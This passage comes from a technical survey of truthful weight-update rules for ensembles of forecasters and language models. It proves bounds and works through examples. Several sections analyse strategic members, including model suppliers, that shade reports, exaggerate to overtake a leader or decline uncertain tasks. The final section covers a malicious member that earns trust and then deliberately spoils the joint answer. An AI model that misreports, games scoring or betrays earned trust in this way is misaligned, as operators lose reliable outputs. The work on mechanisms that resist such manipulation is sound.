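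If members staked their whole weight in every round, one bad answer could nearly ruin a small member. A member with 1 per cent of the weight that was completely wrong while everyone else was right would drop to 0.01 per cent. The Weighted-Score Update, or WSU, therefore stakes only a fraction $\eta$ of each weight, with $\eta \le 0.5$. Adding the unstaked part back gives

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\bigl(1 - \eta\,(\ell_{i,t} - \bar\ell_t)\bigr), \qquad \bar\ell_t = \sum_j w_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}$$

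This is the linear rule with each member's loss measured relative to the weighted average loss. The new weights sum to one without normalization because the weighted average of $\ell_{i,t} - \bar\ell_t$ is zero.

The proof of truthfulness takes one rearrangement. A member's own loss also appears in the average, multiplied by its weight. Collecting the two terms gives

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\Bigl(1 - \eta\,(1-w_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t} + \eta\sum_{j\ne i} w_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}\Bigr)$$

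The last term depends on the outcome, but the member's report cannot change it. The expected new weight therefore decreases linearly with the member's expected loss, which the honest report minimizes under a proper loss. With quadratic loss, reporting $p$ instead of $b$ lowers the expected weight by $\eta\,w(1-w)(p-b)^2$. In the counterexample, reporting 0.537 would lower the third member's expected weight by 0.00015, roughly the amount it gains under Hedge.

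Switching to WSU changes the weights very little when members report honestly. After the first round of the running example, with $\eta = 0.5$, WSU gives A, B and C weights of 0.365, 0.345 and 0.290, each within 0.001 of the corresponding weight under the exponential rule.

The regret bound is also easy to prove. Let $i^*$ be the best member, and let $D_t = \ell_{i^*,t} - \bar\ell_t$ be its loss minus the average loss.

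1. The best member's final weight is at most 1, and it equals its starting weight times all its factors, so
$$1 \ge \frac{1}{K}\prod_{t=1}^T (1 - \eta D_t)$$

2. Take logarithms and use the inequality $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$, which holds for $x \le 1/2$:
$$0 \ge -\ln K - \eta\sum_t D_t - \eta^2\sum_t D_t^2$$

3. If the program picks members at random by weight, its expected loss in each round is $\bar\ell_t$, so $\sum_t D_t = -R$. Rearranging gives
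$$R \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\sum_t D_t^2 \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta T$$

4. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/T}$ gives $R \le 2\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

Because members report their beliefs, this bound also applies to belief regret. It holds for averaged reports too if the loss is convex. For three models and 1,000 tasks, the bound is 66 points, compared with 23 for Hedge with honest members. Both grow as $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, so ensuring truthfulness increases the regret bound by at most a constant factor here.

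Mortazavi and colleagues note that WSU is the same as an earlier rule called ML-Prod, from *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, when all members share one learning rate. They also show that the link with betting holds in reverse. Any truthful update that computes the new weights from the old weights, the reports and the outcome amounts to a truthful betting scheme whose payments are never negative and add up to the stakes. This limits the alternatives available to a designer.

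WSU assumes that each member tries to increase its own weight, but a supplier that runs several members may want only to increase their combined weight. Suppose two members have equal weights and beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. If both report honestly, their quadratic losses add up to 0.52 whichever answer is right. If both report 0.5, the losses add up to 0.50, so the supplier is certain to gain combined weight. The joint answer in that round is the same either way, but the program can no longer learn which member is better.

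### The test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of National Football League games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, covering two seasons of 267 games each. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second made a forecast for every game. For each ensemble size, the researchers drew ten groups of these forecasters and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group, using quadratic loss.

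WSU had almost the same regret as the linear rule, both when the program picked one forecaster and when it averaged the forecasts. Hedge had lower regret than both, as theory predicts for this loss. The paper left open whether any truthful rule can match Hedge's guarantee for quadratic loss.

All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measures how much worse a truthful rule performs on the same reports. It doesn't measure how much the reports would improve if forecasters knew that honesty was in their interest. The forecasters were competing for places on a public leaderboard, so they may not have reported their true beliefs. WSU stops being truthful for forward-looking members, although the gains from misreporting were negligible in the researchers' examples.

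### When the program consults one member

Partial feedback can give members a direct motive to seek more weight. Mortazavi and colleagues describe an agency that pays a fixed fee to the forecaster it selects and nothing to the others, so each forecaster's expected income is proportional to its chance of selection. A model supplier that charges per call has the same incentive.

The usual remedy for the missing losses is importance weighting. The program divides the observed loss by the probability with which it consulted that member, and sets the other members' estimates to zero. On average these estimates equal the true losses, but a single one can be huge. If a member with 2 per cent of the weight has a loss of 1, its estimated loss is 50. At $\eta = 0.05$, WSU would multiply its weight by

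$$1 - 0.05 \times 50 \times 0.98 = -1.45$$

and a negative weight makes no sense. EXP3, the version of Hedge for partial feedback, avoids this because an exponential is always positive, but it isn't truthful.

WSU-UX, which Freeman and colleagues propose for this case, adds uniform exploration. With a small probability $\gamma$ the program ignores the weights and picks a member at random, so it consults member $i$ with probability

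$$\tilde w_{i,t} = (1-\gamma)\,w_{i,t} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

No estimated loss can then exceed $K/\gamma$, and the weights stay valid if $\eta K/\gamma \le 1/2$. The consulted member's new weight is

$$w_{i,t}\left(1 - \eta\,(1-w_{i,t})\,\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{\tilde w_{i,t}}\right)$$

This is still a straight line in the member's loss, so honesty remains optimal.

The regret guarantee is much weaker than with full feedback:

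$$R \le 2\,(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$$

For three models and 1,000 tasks, this bound is 750 points, which is almost useless because the total loss cannot exceed 1,000. It falls below 0.1 points per task only after about 420,000 tasks. EXP3's regret grows as $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ when members are honest.

The difference comes from step 3 of the proof above, where the error term contains the squared losses of the best member alone. If that member has little weight, the program rarely consults it, and each time it does, the estimated loss is very large. The corresponding term for EXP3 is a weighted average over all members, so a member with little weight adds little to it. More exploration makes the estimates less extreme, but the random picks add to the regret, and the best amount of exploration gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

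Mortazavi and colleagues showed that a better proof cannot improve the regret bound for WSU-UX. For every permitted choice of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and for long enough runs, they found a sequence of losses that makes the regret grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. A better bound had seemed possible because WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3 on the football data.

The main example has two members. The first loses 1 in each of the first 1 per cent of rounds and nothing afterwards, while the second loses nothing in those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards. The first is much better over the whole run, but its bad start reduces its weight to almost nothing. For much of that opening phase, the program consults it almost entirely through exploration, and each of these rare observations produces a very large estimated loss. Its weight recovers later, but by then the noisy estimates and the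 exploration have already caused regret of order $T^{2/3}$. A very low learning rate or a lot of exploration avoids this, but then slow learning or random picks cause regret of the same order.

### Truthful updates with lower regret

That result concerned only WSU-UX, so another truthful rule could still do better. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, a paper later retitled *Productive Bandits*, found several. Their first is a small change to WSU-UX. Before dividing by the probability of consultation, the program shrinks the observed loss to

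$$\ell_{i,t}\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\tilde w_{i,t}}\right)$$

At $\eta = 0.01$, the reduction in loss is 2 per cent for a member that the program consults half the time and 50 per cent for one that it consults 2 per cent of the time.

Zimmert and Marinov explain the change by comparing WSU with Hedge. WSU's linear factor $1-x$ approximates Hedge's exponential $e^{-x}$ but leaves out the next term, $x^2/2$, which is large when the estimated loss is large. Adding that term would bring back the square of the loss and break truthfulness. The discount has a similar effect but depends only on the probability of consultation, which a member's current report cannot affect. With the discount, regret grows as $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, as it does for EXP3 with honest members.

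Their second rule, LB-Prod, doesn't need importance weighting or exploration. When the program consults member $a$ and observes a loss of $\ell$, it subtracts $\eta\,w_a\,\ell$ from that member's weight and shares this amount among all members, including $a$, in proportion to the squares of their original weights. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program consults B, which has a loss of 0.4. At $\eta = 0.5$, the program subtracts 0.06 from B's weight. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so A receives 0.039 of this, B gets back 0.014, and C receives 0.006. The new weights are 0.539, 0.254 and 0.206.

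No weight can become negative under this rule, because the program never divides by a small probability. The regret is at most

$$2 + \frac{K\ln T}{\eta} + \frac{2\eta T}{1-\eta}$$

At the recommended learning rate, LB-Prod's bound for three models is 432 points over 1,000 tasks and about 5,300 over 100,000. The corresponding bounds for WSU-UX are 750 and about 16,200. LB-Prod's guarantee therefore becomes useful after fewer tasks, but it still takes tens of thousands of tasks for the bound to fall below 0.1 points per task.

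A third algorithm keeps regret to order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case and to order $\ln T$ when each member's losses come from a fixed distribution and one member is clearly best. An algorithm can therefore be truthful for myopic members without making regret grow faster, even with partial feedback.

With losses between 0 and 1, being consulted can never raise a member's weight under WSU-UX or LB-Prod. At best, the member answers perfectly and keeps its current weight. A member gains weight only when the program consults a rival that then makes an error. A model that could decline to answer without penalty would therefore have a reason to decline whenever it was unsure. Scoring every refusal as a loss of 1 removes that reason.

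### Crowdsourced feedback for a language model

Hao and Duan's (2026) *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* applies these ideas to people who supply training data. A platform shows its workers two responses from a language model and asks for the probability that the first is right. In a navigation app, for example, one response may state that a road is congested and the other that it is clear. The platform takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on the result. Road sensors later show which response was right, and the platform updates the workers' weights.

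Many crowdsourcing systems instead infer weights by expectation-maximisation. This method treats the right answers as unknown and alternates between estimating them from the weighted reports and raising the weight of workers whose reports are close to those estimates. The first estimate usually follows the majority, so a worker who expects to disagree with the majority gains weight by reporting what the others will report. Hao and Duan prove that for common versions of the method, this can make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Payments for agreement create the same loop, but here the platform could have avoided it by using the sensor data.

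Truthfulness alone does not guarantee low regret. Taking the median report is a standard way to keep workers honest, but it ignores past accuracy. Even if one worker is always exactly right, less accurate workers may determine the median in every round, and its regret then also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Hao and Duan's mechanism multiplies each worker's weight by one minus a small constant times the worker's average quadratic loss on that round's questions. They prove that it is truthful and that its regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ for $N$ workers. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. For platforms that can ask only one worker per round, they propose a variant that discounts losses as Zimmert and Marinov do. With this variant, the best worker's share in simulation came close to 80 per cent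 after 2,500 rounds.

The main update is the linear rule with quadratic loss, and the proof of truthfulness assumes that workers want raw weight. But the platform divides by the total weight when it averages the reports, so a worker's influence is its share of that total, and the objection of Freeman and colleagues applies. A worker who wants a larger share can gain by misreporting, as in the three-member example. Replacing the update with WSU would fix this and keep a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

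The simulations also make Hedge look worse than the theory suggests. Hao and Duan report that, with 50 workers, its regret per round does not fall as the run gets longer. But at the learning rate they use for a 500-round run, a worker that believes 0.7 and wants raw weight would do best by reporting at most 0.707. Exaggeration that small should have little effect on the joint answer, so the simulated workers may have misreported more than was in their interest.

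Their result on unreliable answer keys is more useful in practice. If the recorded answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the reports, a member does best by predicting the record instead of the truth, so it reports

$$p = b + \varepsilon\,(1-2b)$$

If one record in ten is wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), a member whose belief is 0.9 reports 0.82. The report never differs from the belief by more than $\varepsilon$. An operator who knows the error rate can recover the belief $b$ from the report $p$, since $b = (p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

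## Misreporting over many rounds, and how a small learning rate limits it

WSU makes honest reporting optimal for a supplier that cares only about its model's weight in the next round. Most suppliers look further ahead, for example to how much an ensemble will use their model over a month, or to whether it will be kept after a trial period. Such a supplier might accept slightly less weight now to have more later. How much it should misreport depends mainly on how abruptly the weights respond to small changes in total payoff.

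### Picking only the top scorer

Follow-the-leader, the limit of Hedge at a very high learning rate, picks the top scorer, which can reward misreporting. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a single event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob has the best quadratic score if the answer is yes, and Charlie has the best if it is no. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she cannot win by reporting 0.5. If she reports 1 instead, she wins whenever the answer is yes, so her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

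Under Hedge with equal starting weights, Alice's expected weight after this event depends on the learning rate as follows.

| Learning rate | Alice reports 0.5 | Alice reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.7% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26.2% |
| Top scorer only | 0% | 50% |

In this example, Alice does best by reporting honestly up to a learning rate of about 4. Above that, a small lead is so valuable that she does better by misreporting for a chance at one.

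Longer contests have the same problem near the end. Suppose model B trails model A by 0.3 points with one task left, and both estimate the probability of yes at 0.7. If both report 0.7, B stays behind. If B reports 0 and the answer turns out to be no, A loses 0.49 points and B loses nothing, so B overtakes. By reporting a probability far from its own estimate, B raises its chance of winning from zero to 30 per cent. An operator who runs a trial and keeps only the top model gives every trailing supplier this incentive. Frongillo and colleagues mention a case from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where the winner of a 2017 forecasting contest admitted to skewing his predictions.

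### Two rounds under WSU

WSU responds much more gradually, but Freeman and colleagues prove that it isn't truthful for forward-looking members either. Their counterexample has two members, here called J and Q, who start with equal weights. J's beliefs are 0.7 in round one and 0.6 in round two. Q's are 0.4 and then 0, and Q reports them honestly. J wants as much weight as possible after round two.

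Let $d_t$ be Q's loss minus J's loss in round $t$. With two members, the WSU update for J's weight $w$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,w_t(1-w_t)\,d_t$$

J starts with a weight of 1/2, so after round one it has $1/2 + \eta d_1/4$, and the product $w(1-w)$ is then $1/4 - \eta^2 d_1^2/16$. By J's own belief, $d_2$ has an expected value of 0.36. J's expected final weight is therefore

$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[d_1] + 0.36\,\eta\left(\frac14 - \frac{\eta^2}{16}\,\mathbb{E}[d_1^2]\right)$$

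The term with $\mathbb{E}[d_1]$ is highest when J reports 0.7. The last term falls as $d_1$ becomes more variable, so it is higher when J's first report is slightly closer to Q's 0.4, which makes the two losses more alike and keeps J's weight steadier. J wants its weight to stay near one half until round two because it expects to beat Q then, and a win moves the weights most when they are evenly split.

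If J is honest, the formula gives $0.5 + 0.1125\eta - 0.00188\eta^3$. (The published proof prints the last exponent as 2, which appears to be a misprint.) The best first report is approximately

$$0.7 - 0.023\,\eta^2$$

At $\eta = 0.5$ this is 0.694, and J gains four millionths of the total weight. At $\eta = 0.1$ it is 0.6998, and the gain is about one billionth. Halving the learning rate cuts the shading to 1/4 and the gain to about 1/32.

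Freeman and colleagues left open whether WSU can create larger incentives than this. It can if more rounds remain. If J expects to keep beating Q until it holds nearly all the weight, its best first report is lower by roughly $0.13\eta$, or about 0.64 at $\eta = 0.5$. The largest gain over runs of different lengths is still only about a ten-thousandth of the total weight. A supplier would hardly notice this gain, but the misreport is large enough to affect the joint answer.

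### A limit on every report

Frongillo and colleagues prove a general limit on misreporting for a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. These rules choose the weights $w$ that maximise

$$\eta\sum_i w_i\,U_i - \mathcal{R}(w)$$

where $U_i$ is member $i$'s total payoff and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty for concentrating the weights. Without the penalty, all the weight goes to the top scorer. With the penalty $\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$, the rule is Hedge.

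A rule is $\gamma$-approximately truthful if every report further than $\gamma$ from the member's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives the member a higher expected payoff whatever its rivals report. A more common definition requires only that members gain little by lying. An operator can satisfy that definition by mixing the weights with equal weights, but this shrinks every incentive, including the incentive to be accurate, so members might report almost anything. The first definition keeps the program's information good because it limits the reports themselves.

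For exponential weights with the quadratic score, Frongillo and colleagues obtain $\gamma = 4\eta$ at any rate below 1/4. The result covers members that care about their weight in the next round, in the last round, or in any mixture of later rounds. For Hedge alone, a short version of the argument gives a tighter limit:

1. Hedge ignores the order of results, so the argument can treat any report as if it were the last one before the weight that the member cares about. Hold all other reports and outcomes fixed.

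2. Let $b$ be the member's belief and $p$ its report. Setting the derivative of its expected weight to zero gives
$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{yes}}}{A_{\text{no}}}$$
where $A = w(1-w)$ measures how strongly the member's later weight responds to its total payoff after each answer. If the response is the same for both answers, honesty is best.

3. Changing the answer from yes to no changes every member's payoff by at most 1, so it changes the log-odds of the member's weight by at most $2\eta$. The logarithm of $w(1-w)$ never changes faster than the log-odds do. Hence $\ln(A_{\text{yes}}/A_{\text{no}})$ lies between $-2\eta$ and $2\eta$.

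4. The log-odds of the best report are therefore within $2\eta$ of the log-odds of the belief. A change of $x$ in log-odds changes a probability by at most $x/4$, so the report is within $\eta/2$ of the belief.

5. The member doesn't know the other outcomes, but steps 2 to 4 hold for all of them. If $\eta$ is below 1/2, the expected weight is a concave function of the report. So whenever a report is more than $\eta/2$ too high or too low, moving it back to that limit helps, however the other rounds turn out.

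The version by Frongillo and colleagues also covers other penalties, with looser constants. It requires that the response $A$ not change too abruptly as the totals change. If $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which $\ln A$ can change, then $\gamma = (\beta+1)\eta$, and they use $\beta = 3$ for exponential weights. A quadratic penalty fails this condition because it can set a weight to exactly zero, and a small change in payoff then has no effect.

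A learning rate of 0.094 suits three models and 1,000 tasks. At that rate, the published limit is 0.38, which is too loose to be of much use, and the tighter limit is 0.047. At a rate of 0.01, the two limits are 0.04 and 0.005.

The falling rate $2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ starts well above 1/2, so for three models the argument applies only from about round 17. AdaHedge is a harder case because it computes the learning rate from the members' losses. A member's report can therefore change the rate, which the argument above treats as fixed.

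### What honest-enough reports are worth

If every report is within $\gamma$ of the belief, each quadratic loss differs from the loss of the honest report by at most $2\gamma$. The ensemble's regret against the best member's beliefs is then at most its ordinary regret plus $2\gamma T$. Lowering $\eta$ reduces the second part but raises the cost of finding a good member. Frongillo and colleagues choose $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/(10T)}$ and obtain a belief regret of at most

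$$2\sqrt{10\,T\ln K}$$

For three models and 1,000 tasks, this is 210 points. With the tighter limit of $\eta/2$ and the Hedge bound from earlier, the same calculation gives about $2.1\sqrt{T\ln K}$, or 70 points, at a learning rate of 0.031. WSU's bound was 66 points, but it holds only for myopic members. Plain Hedge with a lower learning rate therefore gives nearly the same guarantee even when members plan ahead, and the regret still grows only as $\sqrt T$.

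An operator who wants one winner at the end of a trial can use the same rule, drawing the winner at random in proportion to the Hedge weights instead of taking the top scorer. Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's accuracy against the true probabilities of the events, and ask how many events a rule needs to find a forecaster within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Hedge needs on the order of $\ln K/\varepsilon^2$ events, and no rule can improve on that order even when forecasters are honest. For three models, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, their explicit bound for Hedge is about 96,000 events at $\eta = 0.0025$, whereas 820 are enough when taking the top scorer if everyone is honest. Much of this difference probably comes from loose constants.

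Instead of using the penalty, the program can add Laplace noise to each member's total and pick the member with the highest result. Frongillo and colleagues show that this is also $\gamma$-approximately truthful when the noise scale is $4/\gamma$. Their proof doesn't work for normally distributed noise, because large values are so rare that a member far behind gains much more from a lucky guess than it loses from an unlucky one, and this imbalance has no limit.

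They also suggest setting $\eta$ even lower than accuracy requires, so that members have less reason to spend effort on strategy.

### When the tasks are related

For these limits, Frongillo and colleagues assume that the events are independent, that members believe they are, and that members do not revise their beliefs in response to outcomes or one another's reports. They also assume that rivals' reports are fixed in advance, so a member cannot plan to influence what others say later, but they conjecture that the result still holds if reports may depend on rivals' earlier actions.

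Without independence, even a very small learning rate doesn't keep reports close to beliefs. Suppose that J believes 0.7 in the first round of a long run with $\eta = 0.1$. J also thinks that a yes would show that the tasks suit Q, and that J would then finish 50 points behind. After a no, the two would finish about level. A 50-point deficit puts J's weight below 1 per cent whatever it reports now, so $A_{\text{yes}}$ is only 0.007, while $A_{\text{no}}$ is 0.25. The formula in step 2 then gives a best report of about 0.06. J reports that yes is very unlikely because its report would barely affect its final weight after a yes.

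J gains only about a third of a percentage point of final weight this way, but the program receives a report that is almost the reverse of J's belief. Tasks in a real ensemble often come from one source, and early results may well reveal which model suits that source. The theory assumes they don't, which is probably its most doubtful assumption for operators.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, relax the assumptions a little. A member may believe that its rivals' reports on a task are related to the outcome, as they would be if the rivals were well informed, but it must still believe that different rounds are independent. The paper shows, with an example like J's, that its own exactly truthful rules also need this independence.

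### Lotteries that are exactly truthful

To remove the incentive completely, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a lottery called ELF for forecasting competitions. For each event, the program awards one point to one of the $K$ members. Member $i$ receives it with probability

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + u_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}u_j\right)$$

where $u_i$ is its payoff. The member with the most points wins. In the first round of the running example, with payoffs of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51, A has a 43 per cent chance of the point, B 37 per cent and C 20 per cent.

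A member's chance of winning the point rises linearly with its payoff, and its rivals' chances fall equally. An extra point can only help, whatever the standings, so a member should maximise its expected payoff in every round, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. A trailing member gains nothing from a more extreme report, because even a very high score can earn it at most one point. In the single-event example, Alice would win with probability 0.39 if she reported 0.5 and 0.30 if she reported 1.

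The lottery discards a lot of information, which matters most in large groups. Frongillo and colleagues consider a group of one perfect forecaster and 99 who are always wrong. The perfect forecaster has a 2 per cent chance of winning each point, and the others have about 1 per cent each. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two points on average, while the luckiest of the others usually has at least four.

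ELF provably needs on the order of $K\ln K$ events, an improvement on the $K^2\ln K$ of the original analysis. The lower bound applies to every truthful rule that awards one point per event, treats all members alike and never lets a better report by one member help another. Under the original analysis, 100 forecasters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ require around a million events. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events.

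### From competitions to weights

Freeman and colleagues turned ELF into an update rule by rerunning the whole competition in every round. The program redraws the lotteries for all past tasks and consults the member that wins the most points. A member's weight is its chance of winning this rerun.

Plain ELF fails in this role. If two members always report 0 or 1 and exactly one is right, that member is certain to get the point. The lottery is then no longer random, and the rule becomes follow-the-leader, which can be wrong in almost every round on an alternating sequence. The modified version, ELF-X, compares each member with the average of all members, including itself. In the same situation, the right member gets the point with probability only 3/4.

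ELF-X is truthful for forward-looking members, but Freeman and colleagues could not prove that its regret per task shrinks to zero. On the football forecasts, the regret appeared to shrink, most clearly with five members. ELF-X still did worse than WSU, especially in large ensembles, and Freeman and colleagues recommend WSU in practice even for forward-looking members. In a simulation with 50 members where the best group changed halfway through, ELF-X briefly overtook the other rules after the change because it had moved less weight to the early leaders.

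Komiyama and colleagues found the first exactly truthful rule for forward-looking members with a proven regret bound. Their rule, FPL-ELF, hands out penalty points instead of prizes. In each round it does the following for every past task:

1. It draws one member at random, with equal probabilities.
2. It gives that member a penalty point with probability $1/2 + \ell/4$, where $\ell$ is the member's loss on the task.

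FPL-ELF then consults the member with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random. Using penalties instead of prizes helps prove the regret bound, which depends on how often the leader changes. If the program kept its old draws and added only the newest one, the leader could lose its place only by being drawn, which happens with probability $1/K$, so the leader would rarely change. FPL-ELF instead redraws everything in every round, because the proof of truthfulness requires it, but each member's chance of being consulted in any given round is the same either way.

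The regret is of order $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for Hedge with honest members. It is larger because each task counts for or against only one member. The constants are also large. One term of the bound, $16\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, is alone 919 points for three models over 1,000 tasks.

The running example shows how much exact truthfulness slows convergence. The table assumes that A, B and C earn their average payoffs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 in every round, and uses a normal approximation for the lotteries.

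| Rule | Tasks until A has 95% of the weight | Largest misreport that can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, $\eta = 0.1$ | 295 | 0.05 |
| Hedge, $\eta = 0.01$ | 2,900 | 0.005 |
| ELF-X | 1,800 | None |
| FPL-ELF | 15,000 | None |

FPL-ELF is slow because A's chance of a penalty point in each lottery, 18.3 per cent, is very close to B's, 19.2 per cent. Komiyama and colleagues chose $1/2 + \ell/4$ to keep the noise predictable in the regret proof. Their proof of truthfulness covers a family of lotteries, including one in which the penalty probability is essentially the loss itself. With that lottery A would need only about 400 tasks, but the rule would have no proven regret bound.

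Hedge with a low learning rate looks like the better choice for most small ensembles. It learns much faster and gives a usable guarantee, provided the operator can accept reports that are off by a few hundredths. Exact truthfulness makes more sense where members would otherwise try hard to game the rule.

### Partial feedback and the open lower bound

Komiyama and colleagues also adapted their rule to programs that consult one member per round. With probability $\varepsilon$, the program consults a member at random and records its loss. In all other rounds, it reruns the penalty lottery using only the recorded losses and consults the winner. They set $\varepsilon = (K/T)^{1/3}$, so with three models and 1,000 tasks the program records a loss in about 144 rounds. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}K^{1/3}\log T$. They know of no earlier rule, even an approximately truthful one, that has vanishing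 regret with forward-looking members and partial feedback.

A report in an unrecorded round does not affect the member's weight, so a member that could recognise such rounds would have no incentive to report honestly in them. The operator therefore has to make recorded and unrecorded rounds indistinguishable to the members. If the operator can pay for one extra call per round, to a randomly chosen member, the regret falls back to order $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$.

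Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful rule for forward-looking members can do better than order $\sqrt{TK}$ with full feedback, but had not proved it as of February 2025. They show that the obvious improvement, giving every member its own penalty draw for each task so that no loss goes unused, breaks truthfulness even with two members and two rounds. Because both members' losses depend on the same outcome, a member's chance of winning depends on how often it and its rival fail together, as well as on its own expected loss. If the rival reports 1 and the member believes the probability is 0.5, then with suitable beliefs about the other round, the member can gain by reporting less than 0.5, so that it does well when the rival does badly.

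## Using an earned reputation to spoil the joint answer

The members in the last two sections aimed only to gain weight. A member may instead use its weight to make the joint answer wrong, or to slant it towards its supplier's product. Truthful updates don't restrain such a member. Under WSU, a member with weight $w$ that reports $p$ instead of its belief $b$ lowers its expected weight by $\eta\,w(1-w)(p-b)^2$. Suppose it believes 0.95 and reports 0.05, with $\eta = 0.5$. The expected loss is 10 percentage points if it holds half the weight, 3.6 points if it holds 90 per cent and only 0.4 if it holds 99 per cent, so the member loses less by lying as it gains control of the joint answer.

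Payments for accuracy can outweigh an expert's modest outside interest in the result. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who vote on software updates for a blockchain, some of whom gain if a particular update is adopted. The update whose approvers have the most total weight wins, and only the winner's quality becomes known. Experts earn a payment for approving a good winner or rejecting a bad one, and pay a penalty for approving a bad one. Both are proportional to the expert's weight.

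Suppose these three amounts are equal. If the outside gain is as large as the payment, an expert can't profit from voting through an update that it gives less than a 44 per cent chance of being good. If the gain is eight times as large, that figure falls to 13 per cent. In approximate equilibrium, the winning update has at least about half the honest support of the best one. But Amanatidis and colleagues assume that experts lie only when they profit from it and receive the outside gain only if the update is good, so their result covers bias but not sabotage.

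### Building a record and then betraying it

The simplest attack is to answer well until the weight is large and then answer badly. Suppose that model A in the running example is malicious. It scores its usual 0.8 per task for 300 tasks while B scores 0.7, so A leads by 30 points. From then on, A scores 0 on every task and B scores 1. The lead shrinks by one point per task, so A stays ahead through 29 failures, draws level at the 30th and falls behind at the 31st. The value of a constant learning rate doesn't change this count, because it scales the lead and the losses equally.

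If the program picks members at random by weight, it loses about 30.5 points to the betrayal at $\eta = 0.5$ and 31 at $\eta = 0.1$. The table compares other updates at $\eta = 0.5$, with every member earning its average before the betrayal.

| Update | Failures until B overtakes A | Points lost in the betrayal | Regret over 1,000 tasks if A stays honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 31 | 30.5 | 2.3 |
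| WSU | 38 | About 37 | 2.2 |
| Hedge, totals discounted by 0.98 per round | 5 | About 5 | About 10 |
| Fixed share, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 5 | About 5 | About 21 |

WSU does slightly worse than Hedge here. When A holds nearly all the weight, a total failure by A multiplies B's weight by only 1.5 under WSU, compared with 1.65 under Hedge.

Fixed share, which moves a little weight from each member to the others after every task, limits how far ahead any member can get. With three members, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a member that is always right while the others always fail levels off at 97.5 per cent of the weight. If it then starts failing and a rival becomes perfect, the rival overtakes it after eight failures. At $\eta = 0.1$, this takes 24 failures. The low learning rates that keep reports close to beliefs therefore weaken the protection.

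The drawback of fixed share is that it keeps giving weight to B and C. If A is honest, this loses about 20 points per 1,000 tasks, but a single betrayal from a 30-point lead loses more than that under Hedge. Discounting appears to lose less in the table, but real payoffs are noisy, and its weights keep responding to the noise.

Hedge performs well by the usual measure, regret, even when A starts spoiling the joint answer. The ensemble loses about 62 points in the first 300 tasks and 30.5 afterwards, or 93 in total. B loses 90 over the same tasks, so the regret is only 3 points, and A did no more damage than it had earlier prevented.

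That is not very reassuring if the later tasks matter more. A member could answer 300 routine questions well and then fail on 30 questions where an error does a hundred times as much harm. The operator can multiply each loss by the stakes of its task, so that a good record on routine questions lets a member do very little damage on important ones. But the learning rate then has to fall in proportion to the highest stakes. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.005, an honest A needs about 5,900 routine tasks instead of 59 to reach 95 per cent of the weight.

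### A malicious member against an honest one

A cleverer attacker can alternate between lying and rebuilding its reputation. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies this with two members who answer yes or no. The honest member is right with probability $\mu$ on each task, independently of everything else. The malicious member knows the right answer, the update rule and $\mu$, but must choose its report before it knows whether the honest member will err. The joint answer is the weighted average of the two reports, and the loss is its distance from the truth. As in Hedge, each error multiplies a member's weight by a fixed factor. Each member can be right or wrong, so each task has four possible outcomes.

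| | Honest member right | Honest member wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious member lies | Loss equals its weight, which then falls | Loss of 1, weights unchanged |
| Malicious member tells the truth | No loss, weights unchanged | Loss equals the honest member's weight, and the malicious member gains weight |

The malicious member can gain weight only when the honest one errs, so rebuilding is slow if the honest member is good.

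If the malicious member must fix its whole plan in advance, Etesami and colleagues prove that lying every time is almost the best it can do. They conclude that the update isn't robust, since a naive attacker does nearly as much harm as an optimal one. That comparison doesn't measure how much harm either attacker does. A member that starts with half the weight and always lies adds only about 1.6 points of loss in total at $\eta = 0.5$. Over a long run, the ensemble's loss per task tends to $1-\mu$, the honest member's loss when working alone.

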